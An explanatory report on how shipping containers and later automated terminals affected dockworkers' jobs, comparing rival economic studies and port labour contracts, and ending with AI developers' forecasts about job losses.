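- Inland transport grows. More boxes need more truck drivers, railway workers and warehouses. Some of this work is new, and some is the packing and sorting that used to happen on the pier.
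- Factories can leave the port. El-Sahli and Upward cite an estimate that 40 percent of Britain's exports in 1964 came from within 25 miles of the port that shipped them. Once distance mattered less, a firm could move to cheaper land or another country. A move takes a job from one place and gives it to another.

A net count of jobs has to include the places that lost work as well as the growing port regions and inland warehouse towns that gained it.

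### How much trade the container added

Handling costs fell quickly, but freight rates did not. The economist David Hummels found that ocean rates rose between 1974 and 1984, and that higher fuel prices offset much of the saving from containers. Bridgman, an economist at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, also describes a long delay before containers brought freight rates down much. At first, shippers gained more from speed and safety. The journey between Europe and Australia shortened from 70 days to 34, and the cost of insuring imports on that route fell from £0.24 a ton to £0.04.

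To estimate the effect of containers on trade, Bernhofen and colleagues recorded the year each of 157 countries first handled them at a port or rail terminal, which 122 did between 1966 and 1983. Using trade data from 1962 to 1990, they compared pairs of countries that both had container facilities with pairs in which at least one did not. They estimated that after 15 years containers had increased trade between rich countries by 1,240 percent and trade between all countries by 900 percent.

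These numbers are too large to describe world trade as a whole. A 900 percent increase is tenfold, but world trade grew only about sevenfold in real terms from all causes between the early 1960s and 1990. An average over many pairs of countries can be this high because trade that starts very small can multiply many times. The economists also found that, in the full sample, trade between the countries that adopted containers was growing at a different rate even before adoption. They therefore advise caution in crediting the container with the extra trade.

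Their other method gives much smaller numbers. It compares products that could go in a container with products that could not, using a classification German engineers made in 1968. Between rich countries that had both adopted containers, trade in suitable products grew 17.4 percent more than trade in unsuitable ones. Among all pairs of countries that had both adopted containers, the difference was 14.1 percent and took 10 to 15 years to appear. Bernhofen and colleagues think these estimates are more likely to reflect cause and effect. The estimates could be too low, because faster ports may have helped other cargo as well.

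Later economists have cited the paper for very different figures. Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua (2018), in *The Local Impact of Containerization*, report that containers caused trade to grow by more than 1,000 percent. Gray and Wright (2022), in *A Rising Tide?*, give 350 percent over 20 years. Neither paper repeats the warning about cause.

Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *All aboard*, built a model of the world's trading cities, fitted it to data for 1990, and then removed the container from it. They concluded that containers had raised world trade by 4.2 percentage points of GDP and world welfare by 3.4 percent, after subtracting the cost of the land that ports use. This is good evidence for the optimistic view that people gained on average. However, welfare in such a model depends mainly on what people can afford to buy, and economists who build these models generally assume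 that everyone has work.

### Growth near container ports

Brooks and colleagues asked whether American counties near container ports grew faster than others. A simple comparison would mislead, because shipping lines may have chosen places that were already growing. The economists therefore used each harbour's depth in 1953 to predict where container ports would develop. Ordinary cargo ships had little use for depths beyond 30 feet, but container ships needed them, and dredging was expensive. A very deep harbour made a container port more likely for reasons that had little to do with the local economy.

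Brooks and colleagues (2024) compared 3,023 counties between 1950 and 2010. They estimate that the container made population in counties within 100 km of a container port grow about 70 percent more than in counties over 300 km away, with a wide margin of error, from roughly 20 to 140 percent. The effect weakened with distance and disappeared at about 300 km. In the summary published with their data, they also report that the container made counties near container ports grow twice as fast as other coastal port counties.

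The results for jobs are weaker. Employment grew about 40 percent more in the nearest counties, but the margin of error includes zero. Neither pay per employee nor the share of workers in manufacturing differed clearly. Median income grew about a third more. Transport support services, such as cargo handling and towing, gained about 0.3 percentage points of local employment. Population grew most in counties that had been thinly settled or had little manufacturing in the 1950s, where land for a terminal was cheap.

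The timing casts some doubt on the size of the effect. Container services to Europe began only in 1966, but by 1970 the nearest counties had already gained almost 40 of the about 55 percentage points of extra population growth they had gained by 2010. Counties near deep harbours were probably growing for other reasons too. Brooks and colleagues found that these counties had grown no faster than others between 1910 and 1950, and their result held when they left out counties near naval bases, but these checks can't rule out a cause that began in the 1950s.

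Even if the estimate is right, it compares places, and the economists say their method cannot separate new growth from growth that moved from elsewhere. They think movement alone is an unlikely explanation, since about half of the 1950 population would have had to relocate. This argument is not very convincing, because the US population doubled over the period. Many of the additional people could have settled near ports instead of elsewhere, without anyone relocating or the country gaining a job.

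Other researchers have found little or no local gain:

- Ducruet and colleagues studied port cities worldwide and also used natural harbour depth. Cities suited to containers gained a great deal of shipping but, on average, no extra population. The ports of Antwerp and Rotterdam cover more than 30 percent of their metropolitan areas, and the land, traffic and pollution can cancel the benefit of better access to markets. Brooks and colleagues did find extra growth in world cities within 200 km of a container port, so the gains may go to the surrounding region more than to the port city.
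- Potter (2010), in *Boxed In*, looked at county employment between 1970 and 2007 in industries ranging from iron-ore mining to bookstores. He concluded that ports were not engines of regional growth, and that port cities paid local costs for national benefits. But his method held population density constant. If a port attracted people and jobs together, that could hide part of its effect.

In *Rise of the Machines*, a 2017 conference poster, Gomtsyan used census data for 55 American port areas between 1950 and 1980 to examine containerization's local effect on dock jobs and unemployment. After 1960, the share of workers employed as longshoremen fell more in areas that had started with more longshoremen. Unemployment also fell more in those areas, and he concluded that new opportunities had outweighed the lost dock work.

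The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The result for unemployment barely passes the loosest conventional test of statistical significance, and unemployment doesn't capture all lost jobs, as the British port districts showed. Gomtsyan found no effect on the size of the cities and could not link the container to growth in either manufacturing or services, so the poster does not identify where the new jobs were.

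### Jobs gained and lost through trade

Gray and Wright come closest to a net estimate, because they count the losses from imports as well as the gains from exports. They divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and used each market's mix of industries in 1959 to measure how exposed it was to the growth of trade between 1966 and 1980. A town was exposed to exports if it made exportable machinery, for example, and to imports if it made goods that were now arriving from abroad. They predicted trade from the dates when foreign countries opened container facilities, to separate the effect of trade from other local changes.

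The measure of jobs here is the employment rate, the share of working-age people with a job. The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

| | Exports | Imports |
|---|---|---|
| Change in employment rate per point of exposure, 1970s | +1.83 | −1.24 |
| Average exposure, in points | 2.02 | 2.24 |
| Average change in employment rate, in points | +3.7 | −2.8 |

The net gain was about 0.9 percentage points in the 1970s. It came from manufacturing and faded, with no significant effect by 2000. The effect on median income was an increase of about $2,700 in 2012 dollars, roughly nine percent of its total rise over the period.

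The United States had roughly 120 million people of working age in 1970, so a gain of 0.9 points would be about a million jobs. The country lost about 69,000 dockworker jobs between 1967 and 1986, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable, for two reasons. Gray and Wright point out that they estimated differences between places, which leaves out anything that affected every place equally. Their average exposure also covers the growth of American trade from all causes, including the tariff cuts that governments agreed in the 1960s. The million jobs would therefore come from all the growth in trade, and containers caused only part of that growth.

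Still, the calculation makes the optimists' case plausible. Dock work was a tiny part of the economy, so even a modest effect on trade could have replaced 69,000 jobs somewhere. The calculation also shows that comparing dock jobs with new jobs leaves out most of the job losses. In the same estimates, imports reduced the employment rate by 2.8 percentage points, far more than the docks could account for. Gray and Wright list Cleveland, Detroit, Toledo and Pittsburgh among the cities that lost most, and Charlotte, Houston, Los Angeles and Atlanta among those that gained most.

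People moved into the gaining areas much more readily than they left the losing ones. Gray and Wright attribute this to housing. Builders put up new homes where jobs were growing, but the existing houses in declining cities remained and became cheap, which gave people a reason to stay. Homeowners there lost part of their savings as well as their local jobs.

Forecasters did not expect containers to put factories at risk. In the late 1950s the Harvard economist Benjamin Chinitz studied freight in the New York region and predicted that containers would help its factories ship to the South more cheaply than their rivals in New England and the Midwest. He thought transport costs would not affect clothing, the region's largest manufacturing industry. According to Levinson, whom Bernhofen and colleagues quote, nobody foresaw the huge growth in long-distance trade, and forecasters in the 1960s mostly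 assumed that existing trade would gradually shift into containers. Levinson also observes that Macy's in Manhattan can now buy a dress more cheaply from Malaysia than from the city's garment district.

### Why there is no net count

A net count would compare actual employment with what it would have been without the container, with all else unchanged. Tariffs fell in the same years, and computers later changed how firms managed their supplies. One study that Bernhofen and colleagues cite found that tariff cuts increased trade among rich countries more than three times as much as cheaper transport did between the late 1950s and the late 1980s.

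Total employment also depends on the size of the labour force, interest rates and government spending. A new warehouse may hire people who would otherwise have worked in a shop. Between 1968 and 1973 the United States spent about $8 billion, in 2015 dollars, on container port infrastructure, and that money would have employed people elsewhere. The answer also depends on which countries' jobs one counts. When a factory moved from Ohio to Taiwan, American employment fell but world employment did not change.

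Port agencies and business groups often publish figures for jobs that a port "supports". The California Center for Jobs and the Economy, for instance, counts jobs at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, at their suppliers, and at the businesses where all those workers spend their pay. Such figures can be useful for planning roads or taxes, but they do not subtract the jobs these workers would have had without the port.

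Forecasts that tie regional employment to port traffic have a similar weakness. Monaco and Yamashiro associated the fall in traffic at Los Angeles and Long Beach with a loss of nearly 330,000 jobs in the region in 2009, only about 14,000 of them in transport. A deep recession that year reduced both imports and employment, so most of the lost jobs probably had little to do with the ports.

### The dockworkers who remained

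Records from the West Coast and New York suggest that the workers who kept dock jobs did well. In *Dockworker Earnings, Containerisation, and Shipping Deregulation*, Talley (2002) found that the hourly wages of unionized US dockworkers rose 14.3 percent after the Shipping Act of 1984, which deregulated much of ocean shipping. Wages rose 32.6 percent in the Northeast and 15.2 percent in the West. Talley attributes the increase to stronger bargaining power, because demand for dockworkers had risen, employers had become less willing to risk a strike, and each worker now operated more equipment.

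Peter Hall (2009), whose work El-Sahli and Upward summarize, compared dockworkers, truckers and warehouse workers in American port cities since 1975 with people outside transport, and found that the dockworkers' pay advantage had grown. Peoples, Talley and Thanabordeekij (2006), in *Shipping Deregulation's Wage Effect on Low and High Wage Dockworkers*, found that lower-paid dockworkers on the East and West Coasts gained more than higher-paid ones, but that dockworkers in the South had no significant gain. They attribute the South's result to competition from low-wage, non-union labour. Theofanis, Boile and Laventhal (2009), in *Trends in global port operations and their influence on port labor*, explain that containers made this competition easier because shippers could send boxes inland from many more ports and choose a cheaper one.

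These studies use surveys of different people each year, so they cannot show what happened to someone who left the docks. If low-paid casuals leave an occupation, its average pay rises even if nobody gets a raise. Those who stayed did earn more, but Talley reports that US dockworker jobs fell by another 44 percent between 1989 and 1992.

### Whether dockworkers got the new jobs

None of these American studies followed individual longshoremen into other work, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it suggests that the new jobs were in the wrong place, came too late or paid too little to replace what dockworkers had lost.

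Two of the four cities that Gray and Wright name as winners, Charlotte and Atlanta, are far from the sea. The growth that Brooks and colleagues measured was strongest in counties that had few people in 1950, while most dockworkers lived in crowded old ports. A longshoreman in Manhattan could take a bus to Newark, but the warehouses in Reno were across the country. In Britain, where El-Sahli and Upward did follow individuals, dockers were no more likely to move house than similar men.

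Many dockworkers were also too old to wait for the extra growth near container ports. More than a quarter of New York's dockworkers were 55 or older in 1963, and that growth was still building up in 2010. Their children could have benefited in Houston or Los Angeles, even if not in Brooklyn.

Trucking was the most obvious alternative, since every container needs a driver at some point. *Wages and Working Conditions of Truck Drivers at the Ports* (Monaco, 2010) found that port drivers in Los Angeles and Long Beach earned about $35,000 a year after truck expenses and worked 11.2 hours a day. At five days a week for 50 weeks, that comes to about $12.50 an hour. Dockworkers at the same ports averaged $62.44 an hour in 2021, according to the Economic Roundtable, a research group critical of port automation. After adjusting for inflation, the drivers earned roughly a quarter as much.

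Port trucking was not always a worse choice than other trucking. Peoples and Talley (2004), in *Owner-Operator Truck Driver Earnings and Employment*, found that after deregulation, the earnings of drivers who owned their trucks in the 50 busiest port cities rose relative to those of other owner-drivers.

Cities that lost their port traffic often recovered. Morris (2017), in *To Understand Automation's Impacts, Consider the History of Ports*, observes that London, San Francisco and New York are all richer than when they lost theirs, but that the well-paid dock work that had supported their working-class neighbourhoods never came back.

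## Automated container terminals and competing job counts

After containerization, dockworkers had three main jobs: lifting boxes on and off ships, moving them around the yard, and checking trucks through the gate. Terminal operators now have machines for much of this work too. In May and June 2022, two groups of researchers published studies of the same automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach. The group paid by the employers concluded that automation had given dockworkers more hours, while the group paid by the union concluded that it had eliminated 572 dockworker jobs a year.

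### What the machines do and what people still do

At an automated gate, cameras and radio tags record the truck and container numbers. At many terminals, a clerk in an office then checks the details on a screen. In the yard, cranes on rails stack the boxes with nobody in the cab, though a worker may take over by remote control for the last few inches. Driverless vehicles carry boxes between the yard and the ship. At Long Beach Container Terminal, four people can control all 48 yard cranes at once, according to LAist, a Los Angeles news site.

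People still operate the cranes that load and unload ships at the largest US ports. They also fasten and release the boxes on deck (lashing), repair equipment, and handle problems the software can't. Rebecca Schlarb, a former clerk who became an automation coordinator at Long Beach, watches six monitors and sorts out breakdowns. She told NPR that the system fails two or three times a shift (republished by LAist as *Workers Here At America's Busiest Ports Are Fighting The Robots*, 2022).

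Longshore workers interviewed for the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2024) disputed promoters' frequent claim that automation takes over the hardest physical work. They said that lashing, among the most dangerous and tiring jobs on the docks, is also one of the hardest to automate. The workers whom machines have replaced are mostly drivers in the yard.

The US Government Accountability Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, compared the ten largest US container ports with ten large foreign ones. The table, based on its *Port Infrastructure* (2024), shows how many ports in each group had at least one terminal using each technology in June 2023.

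| Technology | US ports | Foreign ports |
|---|---|---|
| Automated gates | 10 | 10 |
| Automated yard cranes | 4 | 9 |
| Driverless container vehicles | 1 | 7 |
| Automated straddle carriers, which both lift and carry boxes | 1 | 0 |
| Remotely operated ship cranes | 0 | 6 |

People use "fully automated" loosely. CBS News applies it to terminals where machines both stack the containers and carry them across the yard, and counts three in the United States, all in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Terminals that automate only the stacking are "semi-automated". Hundreds of people may still work at either kind of terminal on a busy day.

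### Two studies of the same terminals

Both studies looked at Long Beach Container Terminal and at TraPac in Los Angeles. They appeared while the West Coast union, the ILWU, and the Pacific Maritime Association were negotiating a contract to replace one that expired on 1 July 2022.

Nacht and Henry (2022) argued for automation in *Terminal Automation in Southern California*. Michael Nacht is a professor of public policy at Berkeley, and Larry Henry founded the company ContainerTrac. Employers commissioned the report during the pandemic, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Summary* (2022). Flaming and Burns (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Someone Else's Ocean*, written for the Economic Roundtable with funding from the ILWU's longshore division. Daniel Flaming said that the union had no say in the content.

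| | Nacht and Henry | Flaming and Burns |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The employers' association | The union |
| Years | 2015 compared with 2021 | Losses in 2020 and 2021 |
| Measure | Change in paid hours at the terminals | Fall in labour per container, converted into jobs |
| Main result | Hours up 31.5% at the automated terminals and 13.9% at the others | 572 full-time-equivalent jobs lost a year |

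Nacht and Henry counted union dockworkers' paid hours, leaving out mechanics and port guards. They also reported that the union's registered workforce grew by 11.2 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach, compared with 8.4 percent at the other West Coast ports. That comparison is weak evidence about automation, because the two automated terminals handled less than a fifth of the containers in the two harbours.

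Flaming and Burns used two measures, according to the UCLA Labor Center. One is hours of dock work per container. The other is the ratio between hours worked on the ship, which automation has barely touched, and hours worked on land. If land work shrinks relative to ship work after a terminal automates, the shortfall gives an estimate of the lost hours. They estimated the loss at 572 to 627 jobs, or 4.4 to 4.8 percent of the roughly 13,000 people who work on the two ports' docks in a typical year.

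Both sides used data from the employers' association, so their disagreement did not come from having different records. Nacht and Henry also used data from the ports. The association data used by the Economic Roundtable included more than 25 million records of individual shifts since 2010.

### Why the counts disagree

Nacht and Henry report that the automated terminals more than doubled the number of containers they handled between 2015 and 2021, while paid hours rose by 31.5 percent. Labour per container must have fallen by more than a third. They also write that the automated terminals processed containers up to twice as fast as the others, but the chart behind this claim shows containers per hour of union labour. By that measure, a terminal that is twice as fast uses half as much labour per container.

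So both studies imply that automation saved labour on each container, but they disagree about what would have happened to the cargo without it. A hypothetical terminal shows how much this difference matters.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Containers a year | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Hours per container | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Hours worked | 200,000 | 260,000 |
| Hours the same containers would need at the old rate | 200,000 | 400,000 |

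The employers can report that hours at this terminal rose by 30 percent, while the union can report that automation eliminated 140,000 hours, the difference between 400,000 and 260,000. Both statements are true, but neither shows whether the port as a whole now has more work or less. That depends on where the extra 100,000 containers would have gone if the terminal had not automated.

| Where the extra containers would have gone | Change at the automated terminal | Change at its neighbours | Change for the port |
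|---|---|---|---|
| All to other ports | +60,000 hours | 0 | +60,000 hours |
| 30% to neighbouring terminals, the rest to other ports | +60,000 hours | −60,000 hours | 0 |
| All to neighbouring terminals | +60,000 hours | −200,000 hours | −140,000 hours |

The employers' measure is right for the port only if none of the extra cargo would have come there anyway, and the union's is right only if all of it would have. In this example, the port's dockworkers lose hours if neighbouring terminals would have handled more than 30 percent of the extra containers.

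The same calculation gives a similar threshold for the real terminals. Hours there rose 31.5 percent and containers at least doubled, so dockworkers at the two ports lost work if conventional terminals would otherwise have handled more than about 31 percent of the added containers. This assumes that the conventional terminals would have needed as many hours per container as the automated ones did in 2015.

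Flaming and Burns argue that most of the automated terminals' growth came from neighbouring terminals. The two automated terminals handled 9 percent of the ports' containers in 2013 and about 18 percent after automating. Total port traffic grew by a little over 30 percent between 2015 and 2021. If the automated terminals' share was still about 9 percent in 2015, their traffic grew to about 2.6 times its 2015 level while traffic at the other terminals rose by about 17 percent, so most of their growth came from taking a larger share. According to Schmidt (2022), in *Why does the U.S. lag other nations so badly*, Flaming and Burns also point out that the automated terminals had become physically larger. A bigger site would have attracted more containers, and more hours, even with conventional cranes.

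The employers' best argument is that the ports were full. At times during the pandemic, more than 100 ships waited offshore for a berth. Shippers could also send goods for the Midwest through Canada, the Gulf or the East Coast, which saved them up to $1,000 per container, according to a 2020 analysis that Nacht and Henry cite. Automated terminals handled 44 percent more containers per acre than conventional ones, so without automation some of the containers they took in 2021 would probably have waited longer or gone elsewhere. But the congestion was unusual, with traffic 17 percent higher in 2021 than in 2020. In most earlier years, the conventional terminals probably had room for much of the cargo that moved.

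This suggests that automation reduced the total hours of dock work in the two harbours, but by less than the union's figure. Cargo growth hid the loss. The Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* (2025) notes more generally that rising or falling trade may outweigh the effect of automation on jobs.

### Problems with the figures themselves

The employers' result depends partly on its starting year. Nacht and Henry call 2015 the last year before automated operations, but the UCLA Labor Center dates TraPac's first automated equipment to 2014. Long Beach was rebuilding its terminal in phases over about a decade. If construction or early automation had already reduced hours by 2015, measuring from that year overstates the growth compared with earlier levels.

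The union's headline figure of 572 lost jobs has a different problem, a mismatch with the reported loss of hours. Transport Topics' *Port Automation Hurts Economy, Says Study Funded by Longshore Union* (2022) reports that automation eliminated 535,848 hours and $41.8 million in wages a year. That is only 937 hours for each of the 572 jobs, less than half of a full-time year of 2,080 hours. The lost hours equal about 258 jobs at 2,080 hours each, or about 357 at the ports' average of 1,500 hours per worker. Either the hours figure leaves something out or the job figure is too high. The lost hours were 2.7 percent of the roughly 19.5 million worked on the two ports' docks each year.

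The job-loss figure also grows with traffic. A terminal that saves 0.7 hours per container is counted as losing 70,000 hours if it handles 100,000 containers and 140,000 if it handles 200,000, even when all the additional containers are new to the port. Flaming and Burns measured the loss in two years that included the largest import surge in the ports' history.

None of the 572 was a registered worker who had been dismissed. NPR reported in 2022 that no union dockworker had lost a job to automation in those years, because the contract guarantees them a base income and the surge had kept everyone busy. According to Nacht and Henry, this guarantee, a successor to those of the 1960s and 1970s, provides up to 40 hours' pay a week until retirement. It does not cover casuals, of whom the UCLA Labor Center counts more than 10,000, though many work only occasionally. Casuals must build up hours,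 often over several years, before they can join the register, so they wait longer when a terminal needs fewer hours. Casuals also lost out under the 1960 agreement.

The employers' assurance changed between 2019 and 2022. In 2019 the Pacific Maritime Association published a statement that any reduction in the terminal workforce from automation would have "a negligible effect" on the local economy, and that losing market share would do far more damage. That allowed for some loss of dock jobs. By 2022 the association argued that automation had added work.

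A third study, by the Los Angeles County Economic Development Corporation, supports the union's conclusion, although its researchers largely shared the employers' view of competition. According to the UCLA Labor Center, they treated automation as a likely result of competitive pressure and assumed that it would raise port productivity by 10 percent. They simulated ten years in which machines took over 50, 70 or 90 percent of the port jobs most at risk. In the simulations, the county ended up with between 3,480 and 6,450 fewer jobs than it would have had without automation. These forecasts depend on the assumed share of jobs, so they provide little evidence of how much terminals will actually automate.

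### What "productive" means

The two camps also seem to contradict each other on productivity. Nacht and Henry found the automated terminals far more productive, while Flaming and Burns cite research showing that automated ports are 7 to 15 percent less productive. That range matches a 2017 McKinsey survey of port executives, equipment suppliers and other specialists. Schmidt reports that the respondents thought automation could raise productivity by 10 to 35 percent and cut operating costs by 25 to 55 percent, but that in practice productivity had fallen by 7 to 15 percent and operating costs had fallen by 15 to 35 percent.

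An automated terminal can be slower than a conventional one and still use less labour. The UCLA Labor Center quotes estimates from the credit-rating firm Moody's that automated equipment makes 25 to 30 crane moves an hour, against 30 to 40 for conventional equipment. If the automated crane needs a fraction of the workers, the operator still saves on wages, so it has a reason to automate even if ships don't spend less time waiting. This weakens the argument that automation will attract enough cargo to replace the hours of work it removes.

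### What the GAO could establish

For their 2024 report, GAO staff interviewed 34 organizations, including ports, terminal operators, unions and equipment makers, and visited terminals in the United States, Belgium and the Netherlands. They asked for data on the effects of automation and found that "such data were not available." They also searched studies published since 2018 and judged them too few to support broad conclusions. The report's account of jobs is therefore a summary of opinions, mostly the industry's, since 25 of the 34 organizations were ports or terminal operators and two were unions.

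A few of these people said that automated gates had sharply reduced gate jobs. Others had kept their clerks, who now checked information that machines had captured. Some operators said they needed more people with IT and mechanical skills, and a few were training existing workers in these skills. Most agreed that separating people from heavy machines could make terminals safer.

Two unnamed operators gave the GAO fuller accounts. One built an automated terminal on undeveloped land next to its existing site. Its officials said the equipment needed fewer workers, but the extra traffic from the expansion created hundreds of jobs. The other spent ten years turning its conventional terminals into a single automated one with driverless electric vehicles. Its officials said the terminal had doubled its capacity and become the most productive in the country. They also said that automation had reduced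 longshore jobs and created more skilled ones, and that total labour costs had risen, partly because operations had expanded.

The second description closely matches Long Beach Container Terminal, one of the two terminals in the employers' study. If it is the same terminal, the employers' association presented it as proof that automation adds work, and within two years its managers told federal investigators that automation had reduced longshore jobs. Both claims can be true, because total paid hours can rise while longshore jobs fall, for example if the remaining staff work more hours. The ILWU says the Long Beach terminal lost two thirds of its longshore jobs, a figure the terminal would not confirm to LAist.

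Cost has limited how much operators automate. A few told the GAO that recovering the investment could take 10 to 20 years or more, by which time the equipment would be near the end of its life. One said a worthwhile return requires at least 2.5 to 3 million TEUs a year (a TEU is the equivalent of one 20-foot container), more than most US ports handle. Automated terminals account for about 4 percent of the world's container capacity.

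### Terminals abroad

The clearest count of lost jobs comes from Port Botany in Sydney. Patrick, the terminal operator, brought in automated straddle carriers in 2014, and within two years its workforce fell from 436 to 213, according to the UCLA Labor Center. Port executives in Shanghai, who have an interest in the project's success, claim that automation at the Yangshan terminal cut labour costs by 70 percent. That figure covers costs, not jobs, and Yangshan was a new terminal with no earlier workforce for comparison.

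Automation can fail to bring a port the expected benefits at all, as it did in Auckland. The port had been the most productive in the region for years when it began automating in 2016, and its output fell. Managers then set unrealistic targets, according to the UCLA Labor Center, and injuries increased. Three stevedores died in the first four years. The port abandoned the project in 2022, at a cost of $1.2 billion to the port and the wider economy.

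Nacht has cited Rotterdam as evidence that automation need not reduce employment. He told Schmidt that demand for workers there had grown fourfold in a few years and that the port had 8,000 unfilled positions in April 2022. Those 8,000 positions include all kinds of port jobs, not just dockworkers' jobs at automated terminals, and many European employers were short of staff that year. An international industry representative told the GAO that some European countries consider automation necessary because they lack workers. In that case, the labor shortage would have led to automation, and the vacancies would not be evidence of how automation affects jobs.

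### The West Coast contract of 2023

West Coast employers have had an explicit right to run robotic terminals since 2008. The contract that ILWU members approved in 2023, with 75 percent in favour, kept that right but regulated its use. Terminals that introduce automated equipment must employ a minimum number of people. They may not automate lashing, and remote crane operators must work from the dock. The contract also created the job of "automation clerk" for workers who monitor the machines and resolve problems. If an arbitrator finds that automation has violated the union's right to certain work, the employer must stop automating until it fixes the violation.

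Mechanics' jobs have been slower to appear. Employers often say these jobs replace driving jobs, but a union representative told the UCLA researchers that this was an "empty promise", because very few workers had retrained as registered mechanics. The 2023 contract commits both sides to new training centres for mechanics in Northern California and the Puget Sound region.

### The 2024 strike and the East Coast contract

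On the East and Gulf Coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) wanted to keep most of the new machinery out. In June 2024 it broke off talks with the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance, over an automated gate in Mobile, Alabama, that processed trucks without ILA members. The employers offered to keep the terms of the existing contract, which banned fully automated equipment and required agreement on staffing before a port could use semi-automated equipment. That was not enough for the union's president, Harold Daggett. AJOT, a trade journal, quotes him as saying that the employers were trying to fool members with promises of "workforce protections" and that the union did not "want any form of semi-automation or full automation."

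The union struck on 1 October 2024, closing ports from Maine to Texas. It suspended the strike on 3 October, after employers agreed to raise wages by about 62 percent over six years. Both sides extended the old contract to mid-January 2025 to settle the remaining issues, chiefly automation. Talks broke down again in November over semi-automated yard cranes. Employers said the cranes would let ports handle more cargo on the same land and so support more jobs. The union argued the cranes would be the first step towards replacing its members.

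The dispute renewed attention to the 2022 studies. In its coverage of the strike, SupplyChainBrain reported that the Economic Roundtable had found that automation "eliminated nearly 5%" of about 13,000 jobs. This wording made an estimate of the labour that automation had saved read like a count of people who had lost their jobs.

The union and the employers reached a deal on 8 January 2025, and union members ratified it in February with almost 99 percent in favour. It runs until 30 September 2030. In their joint announcement, the two sides said that the agreement protected current ILA jobs and set up a framework for technologies that would create more of them. The ban on fully automated equipment remained. According to news reports, ports could introduce new technology, including semi-automated machines, but would have to hire additional workers when they did.

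The West Coast guarantees of the 1960s protected incomes, but a hiring requirement also gives the union new positions. It makes each machine less profitable, so operators may install fewer. But it does not guarantee a port's total hours, so a port could hire for every new crane and still offer less work in a bad year for trade.

The dockworkers' contracts on both coasts are still in force in December 2026, and the West Coast's expires first, in 2028. The Pacific Maritime Association, which represents the employers, still argues in its annual report for 2025 that Los Angeles and Long Beach are less efficient than their competitors and are losing market share. Caltrans, California's transport department, describes the evidence on automation as mixed, with jobs growing at some terminals and falling at others. The association has shift records that could show how hours changed across all the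 terminals, and the UCLA researchers have recommended that the industry make its operating data more open.

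## What AI developers have said about jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, forecast that AI could wipe out about half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. In July 2026 Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory wrote that the company did not "see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", according to Fortune (2026). Both may be right, because Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, while McCrory's statement, like the Port of New York Authority's 1967 assurance about regular longshoremen, covered only what had happened so far.

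The container's promoters mostly reassured people. AI developers have done that too, but several have also predicted heavy job losses. Developers have made four claims: that AI will assist workers without replacing them, that tasks will change while jobs remain, that some jobs will vanish while new ones appear, and that job losses will be large. Some executives have made more than one of these claims within a few months.

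### Forecasts of large losses

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) cite Amodei's forecast in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* as an example of the fears they set out to test. Amodei made the forecast in an interview with the news site Axios, where he also said that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent in one to five years. He specified which workers could lose jobs, the size of the loss and a latest date, May 2030, whereas McKinsey's 1967 warning about British dockers gave a size but no date.

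The jobs forecast will still be hard to check. Government statistics sort workers by occupation and age, and no official series counts "entry-level white-collar jobs". Counting office workers under 25 may give a different answer from counting job advertisements for beginners. Amodei also said "could", so a small loss would not strictly prove him wrong. His unemployment forecast is easier to check. The US rate was 4.2 percent in June 2026 and would have to more than double to reach the bottom of his range.

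Amodei proposed a tax on the use of AI models to help people who lose out, but he made no promise on Anthropic's behalf to its customers' workers. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated the forecast and wrote that companies might one day go on paying employees whose work no longer had economic value. He said Anthropic was considering what it could do for its own staff. Such support would resemble the dockworkers' income guarantees, but nobody can enforce it and it would leave out everyone who works elsewhere.

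Amodei gave a much shorter timeline for software. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, according to Fortune (2026). In February, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said the job title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of the year, according to *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* (Munis, 2026).

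Ten days before that report, the programmer Simon Willison posted Cherny's explanation of why Anthropic was still hiring developers. Cherny wrote that someone had to instruct the AI, talk to customers and decide what to build, and that "great engineers are more important than ever" (full remark in Willison (2026)). The two statements are compatible if developers keep their jobs and only the title disappears, but read separately they give opposite impressions. ITPro's *Claude Code creator Boris Cherny says software engineers are 'more important'* treats the remark as reassurance for the present and contrasts it with Amodei's expectation of full automation.

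Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, predicted faster change than Amodei. In an interview with the Financial Times in February 2026, he said AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months. He was forecasting what AI would be able to do and did not say how many jobs would be lost.

### Developers who expect jobs to survive

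In May 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips that AI developers use, told a conference that people would lose their jobs to someone who uses AI, not to AI itself. In June, at a trade fair in Paris, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. Huang accepted that some jobs would disappear and expected others to replace them. His remark about people who use AI allows for large job losses, although it sounds like a promise of augmentation. If one person with AI does the work of three, the other two lose their jobs to someone who uses AI. Longshoremen who worked in the hold could likewise have said that they lost their jobs to crane drivers.

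OpenAI's leaders have changed their account over time. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that whole classes of jobs would go away, but that the world would become rich enough to consider new ways of sharing wealth. Two weeks later Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, said the company had seen no evidence of employers replacing entry-level workers wholesale. In February 2026 Altman said that some employers blamed AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, while others really were replacing people, and that the effect would become noticeable within a few years.

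OpenAI also committed in September 2025 to certifying 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. It could keep that promise even if many of those people were still looking for work.

About a week after Amodei's warning, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the reassurance that is easiest to test. He said AI was making Google's engineers more productive, and that he expected to employ more of them into 2026 because the company could do more. His statement covers only Google's engineers, and outsiders can check it only if Google publishes how many it has.

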